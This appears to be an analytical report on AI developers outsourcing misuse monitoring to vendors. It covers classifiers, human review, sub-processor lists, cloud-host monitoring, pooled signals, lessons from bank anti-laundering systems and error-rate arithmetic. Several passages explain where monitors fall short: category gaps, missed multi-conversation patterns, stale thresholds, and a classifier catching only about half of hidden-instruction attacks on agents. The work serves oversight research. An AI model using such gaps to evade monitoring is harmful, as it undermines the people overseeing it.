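# Risks of outsourcing AI misuse monitoring to trust and safety vendors

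## Misuse monitoring and the parts of it that AI developers buy

Misuse monitoring means detecting, reviewing and acting on attempts to use a released AI model for harm. Such harms include phishing campaigns, sexual images of children, help with weapons, and plans to attack a particular person. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of this work themselves and buy part of it from trust and safety vendors, which sell detection, review, identity checks or intelligence about malicious actors to online services. Social networks, online shops and games were buying these services well before AI developers were.

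Buying misuse monitoring appeals to companies whose user numbers grow faster than their staff, but it brings risks. A vendor that holds users' conversations can leak them. Many developers may come to depend on a few suppliers (vendor concentration), and the same error may then appear in several checks or at several companies at once (correlated failure). When two companies share a job, neither may be clearly accountable for the result (accountability diffusion). How much these risks matter depends on which parts of the job developers outsource, and they outsource some steps much more than others.

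### One conversation, step by step

A scammer might open an account and spend a few evenings asking a chatbot to write text messages that appear to come from a bank.

Monitoring can begin at sign-up, when software scores the account for signs of a bot, a stolen card or a false identity. Developers commonly buy this part because shops and banks need nearly the same checks. Once the account is in use, classifiers check its messages. A classifier is a model that scores a prompt, an output or an account for a kind of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching. Hash matching compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it can catch a known abuse image but not a swindler's newly written message.

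Developers can buy all of this scoring, and small ones do. Luma AI, which makes video-generation models, names Groq, a firm that runs AI models for others, as a content moderation provider in its *List of Subprocessors*. World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional scenes, buys moderation and safety services from OpenAI. The largest developers tend to score content with their own models. OpenAI, for example, says its own models have already flagged the content it sends out for review.

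A high score proves little by itself, because harmless conversations can greatly outnumber misuse. The share of flags that are correct depends on prevalence (the share of all traffic that is misuse), the miss rate (the share of misuse that a check fails to flag), and the false positive rate (the share of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags). Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and that a classifier misses 10 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 that are misuse and 9,999 that are harmless, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

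Patterns in a customer's behaviour help narrow down which flags need review. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud describes a stage between classification and review that scores each customer's behaviour over time. Frequent and severe flags raise the score, as do signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its safety rules). OpenAI similarly looks more at an actor's behaviour across many exchanges than at any single exchange, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. This approach suits the swindler's case, because a polite reminder about an overdue payment looks innocent until there are forty versions of it under the names of six banks.

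Flags also come from outside the system, including from users who report each other. OpenAI receives information from "trusted security and safety partners", and Anthropic lists "intelligence partners" as one of the ways it finds concerning activity. These partners supply threat intelligence, which is information about malicious actors and their accounts, infrastructure and methods, gathered inside or outside the service. A developer can buy this intelligence, but matching it against account histories is harder to outsource because an outsider sees only what the developer chooses to send.

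The flagged conversation then joins a review queue, where it waits for a person or a stronger model to judge it. At Microsoft, the stronger model normally goes first, and people step in when its confidence is below a threshold or it is unavailable. Outsourcing is best documented at the human review step, which is also where developers' practices differ most. OpenAI sends samples to contractors, while Microsoft allows only its own authorised employees to do the review. They retrieve prompts by request number from secured workstations and need a manager's approval each time.

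If the reviewer agrees with the flag, someone has to decide what to do about the account. OpenAI can warn the user, limit or close the account, or stop the user from sharing particular content. Microsoft emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurrent, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. Formally, the developer makes this decision, and OpenAI describes its moderation contractors as assisting its own review and enforcement. In practice the division is less clear, because when a reviewer's label triggers a penalty, the reviewer has largely made the decision. Contractors may also be involved in appeals, since OpenAI tells users to appeal by email or through its support desk and lists several outside companies for customer support.

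Companies refer a few cases to the police or to a child-protection body. American law requires online services to report sexual images of children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Companies have far more discretion over threats of violence. For example, in June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's policies and whether to refer the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because, as it later wrote to a Canadian minister, it had not identified credible and imminent planning. The user later carried out a deadly school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia.

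Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a legal analysis published at the University of Minnesota, not alerting them did not break Canadian law and would not have broken American law. OpenAI now describes its referral criteria as flexible, to allow for users who never state a target, a means and a time, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

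The Canadian case matters for outsourcing because one review settled both questions. A reviewer who closes a flagged case as harmless also prevents a police referral, whoever has the formal power to make one. So a developer that makes every referral decision in-house still depends on its contractors' judgement if contractors decide which cases reach the staff who make those decisions.

Detection can also lead to an offer of help. According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (April 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that keeps a constantly checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When the developer's own system detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, it passes the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available nearby service staffed by people.

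The firm's founder, Elliot Taylor, wants to extend this to users drifting towards violent extremism, probably by combining a purpose-built chatbot with referrals to real-world services. Taylor had not yet decided whether the tool would alert authorities about dangerous users. If it did, a vendor would take on part of the decision that went wrong in the Canadian case.

The last step feeds findings back into the earlier ones. Anthropic's investigators work out what an actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is. The company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to change its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares some findings with governments and others. Vendors can contribute to the findings, and a vendor that runs a classifier can retrain it, but changing the model or the product is the developer's job. This feedback is therefore weak when an outside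 reviewer notices something new. For example, if a contractor sees a strange kind of scam but can only press a "violates" button, the developer learns very little about it.

### What developers disclose about their vendors

Most public knowledge of these purchases comes from privacy paperwork. A sub-processor is a company that handles customers' data on behalf of the service they signed up with. European data protection law gives business customers a say in which sub-processors a supplier uses, so developers publish lists of them. OpenAI (2026) last updated its list on July 9, 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, archived Anthropic's list on July 21.

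| Developer | Vendor | Listed purpose | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | TaskUs | Moderation of content and of GPTs; customer support | API and ChatGPT Business for content; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business for GPTs |
| OpenAI | Accenture | Moderation of content; customer support | API and ChatGPT Business for content |
| OpenAI | Cinder | Software platform for moderating content and GPTs | As for TaskUs, except where customers have zero data retention |
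| Anthropic | Sift, Arkose Labs | Fraud and abuse detection | Everything except Claude for Government |
| Anthropic | Persona, Yoti | Fraud and abuse detection; identity verification | Claude Free, Pro and Max |

(The API is the channel through which other companies' software calls the model. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish.)

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have bought different services. OpenAI lists vendors that supply people to review content and the software they use to do it. Anthropic lists twenty companies, none of them for content moderation, and its abuse vendors deal with who the user is. Nothing on the list indicates that outsiders review Claude conversations, but that doesn't rule it out. According to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of a later capture, from October 2026, Persona, Yoti and Arkose Labs were still on Anthropic's list.

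OpenAI's use of contractors has grown. The April 2025 version of the list (OpenAI, 2025) showed TaskUs and Cinder in their present roles but Accenture only in customer support. By July 2026, Accenture was also moderating content.

OpenAI also limits what it shares with contractors. It may share samples of content that its models have flagged, but the outside platform keeps them only during the review, and the contractors may use them only to assist that review. For a GPT that a customer keeps private, moderation starts only when the customer asks for it, for instance by reporting the GPT. These limits protect privacy but also restrict what a contractor can catch. Someone who sees a sample of flagged items cannot notice what the classifier missed, and may not see the rest of the swindler's forty messages.

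The lists have gaps that are easy to overlook. OpenAI's list covers data under its business data agreement. Its one paragraph on Plus and Pro subscribers concerns only web pages made with ChatGPT Sites, so the list leaves out ordinary consumer chats, where much misuse presumably happens. As of early December 2026, OpenAI tells users in a help page on consumer services that it may send selected portions of content to service providers for data annotation and safety purposes, and that some providers may read content to investigate abuse. It doesn't name the providers. It is reasonable to guess that they include TaskUs and Accenture, but this is only a guess.

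xAI, the maker of the Grok models, now contracts as SpaceXSI. Its data agreement (SpaceXSI, 2026) excludes its contractors and consultants from the definition of "subprocessor", so a freelance reviewer could read flagged prompts without appearing on a subprocessor list. In an extract that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company's privacy policy mentions providers of "support and safety monitoring" but does not name them.

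Under its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the French developer Mistral AI, by contrast, carries out automated moderation and abuse monitoring as a "controller", the party that decides why and how to use data. The addendum defines a subprocessor as a firm that processes data on the customer's behalf. On that wording, a vendor hired only to help Mistral watch for abuse would not count as a subprocessor.

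A vendor's presence on a list is therefore good evidence of a relationship, though its absence is only weak evidence that none exists. The lists also omit volumes, prices and error rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from them whether TaskUs reviews a hundred conversations a day or a hundred thousand.

### When a cloud company does the monitoring

Developers can also delegate monitoring to the company that hosts their model. Many businesses never deal with a model's developer because they use the model through a large cloud provider, which then monitors for misuse. Microsoft runs abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it hosts and does not make customers' prompts or the models' answers available to OpenAI. Some customers with sensitive data can get approval to turn off human review. Automated checks may continue, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

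Amazon Web Services (AWS) reached a similar arrangement less smoothly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, in June 2026, customers who wanted Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models, had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed within AWS.

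Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS now does the reviewing and shares no content with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. These rules also cover Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks and may have people review whatever a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Certain large customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026.

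A developer that hires a vendor such as TaskUs chooses the samples, sets the instructions and can look at the same conversations to check the work. When the host does the monitoring instead, the developer can demand a review but cannot read what the reviewers read. Suppose Anthropic bans the swindler from its own service and the swindler returns through a cloud account. AWS may well catch the scam on its own, but Anthropic never receives the messages that would show it to be the same scam, and AWS does not have Anthropic's record of the earlier messages.

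### Why finance is the main comparison

AI developers publish little about how well their misuse monitoring works, so much of the evidence has to come from industries with a longer record, and banking has the longest. Most countries require banks to look for money laundering among enormous numbers of ordinary payments. Banks do this through transaction monitoring, an automated search for payments that suggest laundering, and the process is close to the one the swindler met. Software raises an alert, an analyst works through a queue of alerts, the bank decides whether to restrict the customer, and it reports to the authorities if the suspicion holds up. Banks often buy the software as regtech, the industry's term for technology that firms buy or build to comply with regulation. They rarely find out what became of their reports, so they struggle to measure what share of laundering they miss.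 Developers have the same problem when they ban an account and hear nothing more.

The arithmetic of rare events applies almost unchanged to AI, as does the buyer's difficulty in seeing what a bought tool has missed. The comparison with finance is weaker in other respects. A payment is a structured record with an amount, a date and two parties, while a conversation is free text that may be fiction, research or a confession. Banks must identify their customers, whereas chatbot users can often stay nearly anonymous. The biggest difference is legal. A bank that fails to report suspected money laundering can be prosecuted, and supervisors inspect its monitoring, including the parts it bought. OpenAI had no comparable duty over the Tumbler Ridge account. Evidence from finance is therefore a fair guide to how bought detection tools perform, but it probably overstates how closely anyone checks them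 in AI.

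## What specialist vendors gain by serving many clients

A company that builds its own misuse monitoring pays for much of it before the first user arrives. Building a classifier that recognises grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes) requires collecting examples, hiring people who can label them, training and testing the model, and retraining it as offenders change their wording. These costs are nearly the same whether the classifier processes a million messages or a billion, so a vendor can pay them once and spread them across many clients.

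### Spreading the cost

As an invented example, suppose such a classifier costs $2 million a year to build and maintain, and each company spends another $100,000 a year connecting it to its own systems. A company that does everything alone pays $2.1 million. If ten clients share the classifier through a vendor, the cost per client is $300,000 before the vendor's profit, and with forty clients it is $150,000. Going from forty clients to eighty saves each only another $25,000. A developer with hundreds of millions of users saves much less per user by sharing, because it already spreads the $2 million over its own traffic. This may be why small developers buy content moderation and the largest tend not to.

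Engineers at Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds tools for finding sexual images of children, produced more than 220 versions of their models across 15 projects in one year, according to Thorn's *2025 Impact*. Few AI startups could do that for a single kind of harm. But donations pay for all of Thorn's technical research, while client fees pay for its work with platforms, so its clients may be benefiting from charity as well as from economies of scale.

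Finance offers better evidence of how heavily fixed costs fall on small firms. In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues studied 3,086 American broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their customers, between 2010 and 2017. From 2014, the Securities and Exchange Commission required firms that hold customers' money and securities to report on their internal controls. Firms that pass those assets on to another broker did not face the new requirement and served as the comparison group.

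The affected firms' IT budgets grew by 24 percent relative to the comparison group. Their annual profits fell by an amount equal to 14 percent of their earlier capital, about a third of the previous average. The rule also had an unintended benefit for customers. About 10 percent of all firms received a complaint in a typical year, and that chance fell by 4.4 percentage points more at affected firms than elsewhere. Misconduct reported by customers fell by 3.6 points more. The likely reason is that better records and communication tools helped managers watch their staff. The savings from avoided damages were modest, however, and at smaller firms the extra IT spending was more than ten times as large.

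The burden depended on firm size. The largest tenth of firms had no clear rise in IT spending and little change in profit, while IT budgets at the rest grew by nearly 29 percent and profits fell sharply. Larger firms that already had good technology roughly doubled their yearly rate of acquisitions in 2014. Market concentration then rose for affected firms, but not for unaffected ones, in the counties where they employed the most people.

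The study concerns compliance technology in general, so it does not compare outsourcing with in-house work. It measures concentration among the regulated brokers, not their suppliers. It supports one premise of the case for vendors, that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most, but it does not show that vendors remove those costs. Much of the software that the brokers installed presumably came from suppliers, and installing it was still slow and expensive. A small AI developer that buys a classifier must likewise connect it, choose its thresholds and find people to review the cases it flags.

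### Rare skills and languages

Skilled people are a fixed cost too, because it is hard to hire someone for a small fraction of a job. For example, a chatbot company that gets three flagged conversations a month in Amharic needs someone who reads the language, knows the current slang and political insults, and can be reached when a threat arrives at night. A vendor with twenty such clients gets sixty conversations a month, enough to keep a part-time reader in practice. The same applies to people who know extremist symbols or can tell a dangerous chemistry question from homework. It also applies to ThroughLine's helplines, which each client would otherwise have to keep checking itself.

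Vendors do not cover every language, though. Thorn added Spanish, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, to its text detection only in 2025. Commercial vendors tend to add a language when enough clients will pay for it, so outsourcing may not help people who speak languages with few speakers.

### Fingerprints of known files

Sharing works best for files that someone has already identified. In hash matching, software calculates a short string, or hash, from each file to serve as its fingerprint. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an offender could defeat it by resizing the picture. Services therefore use perceptual hashes, which depend on how the picture looks.

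In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares, takes 64 pairs of neighbouring squares and records which square in each pair is brighter, producing a string of 64 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their strings differ. A resized copy might differ in two or three positions and an unrelated picture in about 32, so a cut-off between those numbers separates them. A looser cut-off catches more altered copies but also matches more harmless pictures.

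Matching files against fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images suits a shared supplier. Possessing the original images is a crime in most countries, so few organisations can compile a list, but a client needs only the hashes. A file that one company reports can protect all the others, and a company with a thousand users can search the same list as one with a billion. Clients also agree on what a match means. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) notes that sexual images of children were illegal in all but ten countries as of 2023. It also cites an estimate that only several hundred thousand such images have historically circulated, repeatedly. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children passes hashes between platforms. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, does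 the same for terrorist material, and by early 2024 it held more than 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct items. Those matches need more judgement because definitions of violent extremism vary by country.

Thorn combines hash matching with classifiers that look for abuse material not on any hash list. In 2025, 86 companies used its detection products, 43 percent more than the year before, and together they processed 415.3 billion files. The tools flagged 5.3 million files as suspected abuse material. Of these, 1.46 million matched a known hash, and classifiers flagged the other 3.84 million.

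These figures measure volume, and Thorn does not report how many of the 5.3 million flags were correct or how much abuse material its tools missed. At this scale, even a small error rate matters. If the classifiers scored every file and wrongly flagged one harmless file in 200,000, they would produce about 2.1 million false flags, more than half of all the classifiers' flags. The real error rate could be far lower, and the classifiers may not score every file because some clients may use only hash matching.

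Generative AI makes the list less effective, because a newly generated picture is not on it. In 2023 the American centre received more than a million reports in one day because of one viral meme. Automated clustering made the reports manageable because the copies resembled each other. Kelley and colleagues describe a concern that generative AI could produce a similar volume of pictures that are all different.

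### Signals pooled across clients

A vendor may also see patterns that none of its clients can see alone. Suppose an actor makes two suspicious requests a month at each of five AI services, and each service investigates any user who makes five such requests in a month. None of the services would investigate, but a vendor that works for all five and knows that the accounts belong to one person would count ten requests, which is above the threshold.

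Each service could catch the actor by lowering its own threshold to two, but it would then investigate many more ordinary users. Suppose a million of these users each make a suspicious-looking request by accident about once every ten months at each service they use. With a threshold of two a month, a single service would investigate about 4,700 of them every month. If the same million people use all five services, a vendor with a pooled threshold of five would investigate about 170. With a pooled threshold of eight, it would expect to investigate fewer than one and would still catch the actor with ten. Pooling helps because a persistent actor's requests add up across services, and one person rarely makes that many by accident.

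False alarms are not entirely random. A crime novelist or a security researcher may set off the classifiers at five different services, and pooling those flags makes that person look more suspicious than any single service would. The vendor also has to know that the five accounts belong to one person. If each account uses a different email address, they look like five people unless they share a device, a payment card, a phone number or a face. Companies that check for fraud and verify identity, such as Sift and Persona, are therefore better placed to pool flags than companies that review text.

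A vendor that serves five clients cannot necessarily pool their data. Under OpenAI's limits on flagged samples, a contractor such as TaskUs can use the skills it gains with one client in its work for others, but it cannot combine the clients' records.

### What happened when banks tried pooling

Launderers often move money through accounts at several banks, so each bank sees only part of the route. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested pooled detection in *Project Aurora* (2023). The project team generated artificial payments that included laundering schemes, then ran the same detection models on what a single institution could see, on a national view and on a cross-border view. The test covered 29 institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

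Traditional fixed rules, applied by each institution to its own data, caught at most 25 percent of the launderers. Machine-learning models caught more than twice as many. The best model, which analyses the network of accounts and payments, caught about 80 percent when it had the cross-border view. The Hub's headline result is that it detected three times as much laundering and cut false positives by up to 80 percent.

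Pooling accounted for only part of that improvement. Most of the machine-learning models trained on labelled cases produced about 40 percent fewer false positives than the rules even when each institution worked alone, and about 75 percent fewer with a national view. The launderers were simulated, and the team assumed that their habits stay the same over time, whereas real criminals change theirs.

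In *Project Hertha*, the BIS Innovation Hub's London centre and the Bank of England later ran a larger simulation, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The pooled observer was the operator of a payment system, which sees payments between all the banks but knows less than a bank does about each customer. Each model could flag 1 percent of accounts. The operator alone found 39 percent of the illicit accounts, compared with 44 percent for the banks by themselves. When the banks added the operator's warnings to their own checks, they found 12 percent more illicit accounts than before, and 26 percent more when the schemes were of a type absent from the training data. Hertha suggests that a pooled service is useful as a second check but should not replace the client's own monitoring.

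Five Dutch banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, tried pooling real customers' payment data through a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), which they set up in July 2020. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) describes the plan. The banks would send TMNL encrypted payment data, and TMNL would connect the payments, look for suspicious networks and report each pattern to the banks involved without letting them see one another's data. According to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*, the banks also planned to build one screening model together instead of five separate ones, so they wanted to share costs as well as signals.

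TMNL pooled payments above €100 from customers at every level of risk, according to Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024). In 2022 the Dutch government introduced a bill to give joint monitoring a legal basis. The country's data protection authority warned that the bill would "open the door to unprecedented mass surveillance", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022).

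A new EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, then superseded the bill. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*, it lets institutions pool transaction data only for higher-risk customers, or for customers about whom they need more information to decide whether the risk is higher. The Dutch finance minister told parliament that TMNL could continue if it met all the new requirements (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee*, 2024). But in July 2024 the banks decided to wind down its operations because its model was incompatible with the regulation (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024).

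This restriction removes much of the benefit of pooling data. The actor in the invented example made two suspicious requests at each service, so they look like a low-risk customer to each of them. A rule that allows companies to pool data only about people who already look risky would leave that actor out.

It is also hard to say how much the Netherlands lost. According to Tweede Kamer's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2026), the Dutch Court of Audit found that banks file hundreds of thousands of reports with little insight into what those reports achieve. Without a measure of what ordinary monitoring achieves, nobody can work out how much pooling adds.

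### Which gains carry over to AI misuse

Hash matching should carry over almost unchanged to files that users upload to a chatbot, because a known abuse image is the same file there as on a social network. It helps much less with content that a model generates, so there a developer needs a classifier and has to know its error rates.

Protection against stolen cards, hijacked accounts and fraud rings should carry over nearly as well. The same criminals use the same cards and devices at shops and at AI companies, and a shop usually learns that a card was stolen when its owner disputes the charge. Pooled detection needs confirmed cases like these. Hertha's models worked best when trained on confirmed past cases, and the project team concluded that banks would have to keep reporting what became of flagged accounts. AI developers rarely get confirmation of their suspicions about conversations,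 so a vendor that pools those suspicions may mostly be pooling guesses.

The gain is uncertain for scams that run across several AI services. A scammer banned by one developer can move to another, and a vendor that serves both could recognise the device. To recognise the scam itself, the vendor would have to compare conversations across developers. That would raise the objection that the Dutch banks faced, but more strongly, because conversations can reveal more than payments do. Chats with a model also lack the links between accounts that let software trace a network of payments. Aurora's gains are therefore probably an upper limit for AI. Kelley and colleagues observe that platforms' current defences against scams are mostly custom-built, although this may be as much because platforms are reluctant to share as because the scams differ.

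Pooling helps least with new misuse that is specific to one model. Hertha's 26 percent improvement on unfamiliar schemes involved money sent through several banks, which left traces in the payment system. By contrast, a trick that exploits a quirk of one company's model, or a feature that no other company offers, leaves no trace at the vendor's other clients. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test the trick directly. If the trick also works on other models, the vendor can warn its other clients after the first one reports it.

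## Bought-in classifiers

A classifier is the easiest part of misuse monitoring to integrate because it can work as a single request over the internet, in which the client sends text or an image and the vendor returns scores. OpenAI offers other companies a free service of this kind, with step-by-step documentation.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the bank swindler turns to a chatbot run by a small company. The company's software forwards the request to OpenAI, perhaps with the chatbot's answer. According to OpenAI, the service accepts text and images but not audio. A model scores the material in 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "illicit" content, meaning advice on committing illicit acts. Each score is between 0 and 1, and higher scores mean the model is more confident that the material belongs in the category. The service returns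 these scores, a yes-or-no verdict for each category and one overall flag.

The client decides how to act on a classifier's scores. It might block content that scores above 0.9 for violence, send content that scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to a review queue, and let the rest through. OpenAI advises clients to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

Careless clients can misread the reply. Only six of the 13 categories cover images, and an image sent without text scores 0 in the other seven, including sexual content involving minors. That 0 looks like a clean result, but the model did not check the image for that category. OpenAI has a separate classifier for sexual images involving minors, which only approved organisations may use. If a check fails, the reply contains an error instead of scores, and software that doesn't check for errors may let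 the message through. When a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the scores arrive only after the answer is finished, by which time the user may have read it.

### Where the vendor's categories stop

Even if a client reads every field correctly, the scores reflect the vendor's categories, which may not match the misuse the client wants to detect. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A request for instructions might count as illicit, but the swindler's finished text message contains no advice or instructions. If it is a polite reminder about an overdue payment, it fits none of the categories, so a low score would be correct by the vendor's definitions but wouldn't help the client detect the scam.

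Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta lets anyone download, catches some kinds of harm more reliably than others. In tests reported in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), it caught 85 percent of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9 percent of harmless items. It caught only 54 percent of attempts to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in the material they read, and wrongly blocked 10 percent of harmless items. The paper attributes the gap to the classifier's categories, which were written for harmful content and apply only partly to what agents do.

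Results also vary between test sets for the same kind of task. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed an average of 27 percent of harmful prompts across six public test sets, but 2 percent on one set and 50 percent on another. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four dedicated safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged 33 percent of harmless items on average, but the dedicated classifiers could miss more outside the harms their documentation covers.

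Language causes a similar mismatch. In *Bielik Guard* (2026), multilingual classifiers wrongly flagged 16 to 17 percent of Polish prompts, even by their own definitions of harm. *ExpGuard* and *Bielik Guard* each introduce a new classifier and compare it with rivals, which creates an incentive to choose tests on which the rivals do badly. Still, a Polish company would be wise to test a classifier on its own traffic before buying it.

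A larger or slower classifier is not necessarily better. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) used the same data to train a small classifier and one that writes out its reasoning. Under a strict limit on false positives, the small one caught far more of the harmful material. Na suggests that current tests may be too easy to show the benefit of reasoning, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

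### Updates, missing history and new misuse

The client chooses its threshold for a particular model, and the vendor can change that model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and tells clients that policies based on scores may need recalibration. A client that always calls the latest version may learn of a change only when its review queue suddenly grows.

OpenAI has tried to limit the risk that old thresholds will stop working on a new model. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, it says its scores are now calibrated, meaning they represent the probability that content violates the policy. If a score of 0.3 always means a 30 percent chance of a violation, old thresholds should work much as before.

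Calibration is of limited help because it holds for a particular mix of content. A debt-collection chatbot that handles thousands of genuine payment reminders has a very different mix from the one OpenAI used. Two calibrated models can also flag different numbers of messages. A model that is better at separating harmful from harmless messages gives fewer middling scores, so more messages may score above 0.8 even though a score of 0.8 still corresponds to the same probability of harm.

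Missing history is a harder problem, because the vendor scores only what the client sends. The client can include earlier messages from the same conversation, but the forty reminders under the names of six banks may be spread over weeks and several conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a tool for business customers whose conversations it does not keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. A classifier that scores single messages could help find such misuse only if the client stored the scores and added them up by account.

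New kinds of misuse are missing from a vendor's training data until a client supplies examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of cyberattack misuse that Reflection AI, an American developer, built for its own model, Beam. Of the 52,387 training conversations, 53 percent came from deployed systems, 33 percent from software that plays the attacker, and 14 percent from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. At the same thresholds, the deployment data was harder to classify than the artificial conversations. Accuracy was still improving when the training data reached about a million labelled passages.

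Another way to divide the work is to buy examples from specialists and keep the classifier in-house, as Reflection did. Reflection could then combine those examples with deployment data that an outside vendor would have had to ask for.

### What rarity does to a good classifier

When misuse is rare, a classifier at a large chatbot can produce a large number of false flags. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are misuse. A classifier with a miss rate of 5 percent catches 950 of those. If its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags about 100,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless conversations, so only 0.94 percent of its flags are correct.

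For any prevalence p, miss rate m and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When misuse is this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on the false positive rate than on the miss rate. Catching all misuse would raise that share only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent, while cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to 8.7 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

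Vendors' tests can hide this problem because many test sets contain equal amounts of harmful and harmless material. On such a set, 99.9 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A buyer who expects that figure in daily use would instead get roughly 100,000 false flags a day, which would take a large staff to read.

The usual remedy is a second, more careful check. If it kept 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones, 855 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would remain, so almost half would be correct. However, the second check would miss another 95 real cases.

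### Who bears each error

The client can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. The table continues the example with invented but plausible error rates for a single classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate | Misuse missed per day | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.5% | 20 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
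| Middle | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 20% | 0.01% | 200 | 10,000 | 7.4% |

False flags harm innocent users, who may lose an answer or an account or have a stranger read their conversation. They also burden the client, which pays for reviews and handles complaints. Misses mostly harm people outside the contract, such as someone who receives a scammer's text message. That person may never learn that a chatbot wrote it, so the client hears about false flags much sooner than about misses. Commercial pressure therefore tends to raise the classifier's threshold.

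Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made the trade-off between false positives and misses explicit when they built classifiers to detect cyberattack misuse of Google's Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate.

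These weights apply to error rates, and harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, one missed attack therefore counts as much as about 10,000 false flags, although the weights seem to favour the innocent user ten to one. Under these weights, the middle of the three settings in the table would be the best. A client who buys a classifier can still choose the threshold, but the vendor has already decided which errors to train against.

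### Audits of commercial moderation services

Independent measurements of commercial classifiers are rare, and the most thorough one covers hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit that in 2024 sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit is closing. The audit used four collections of human-labelled text, each with equal amounts of hateful and harmless material. Because the services define hate differently, the auditors picked the categories that best fitted each collection and took the highest of their scores.

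The next table shows the results for two of the collections. Civil Comments contains longer and more explicit comments, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains mostly implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or irony instead of slurs.

| Service | False positive rate, explicit | Miss rate, explicit | False positive rate, implicit | Miss rate, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
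| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

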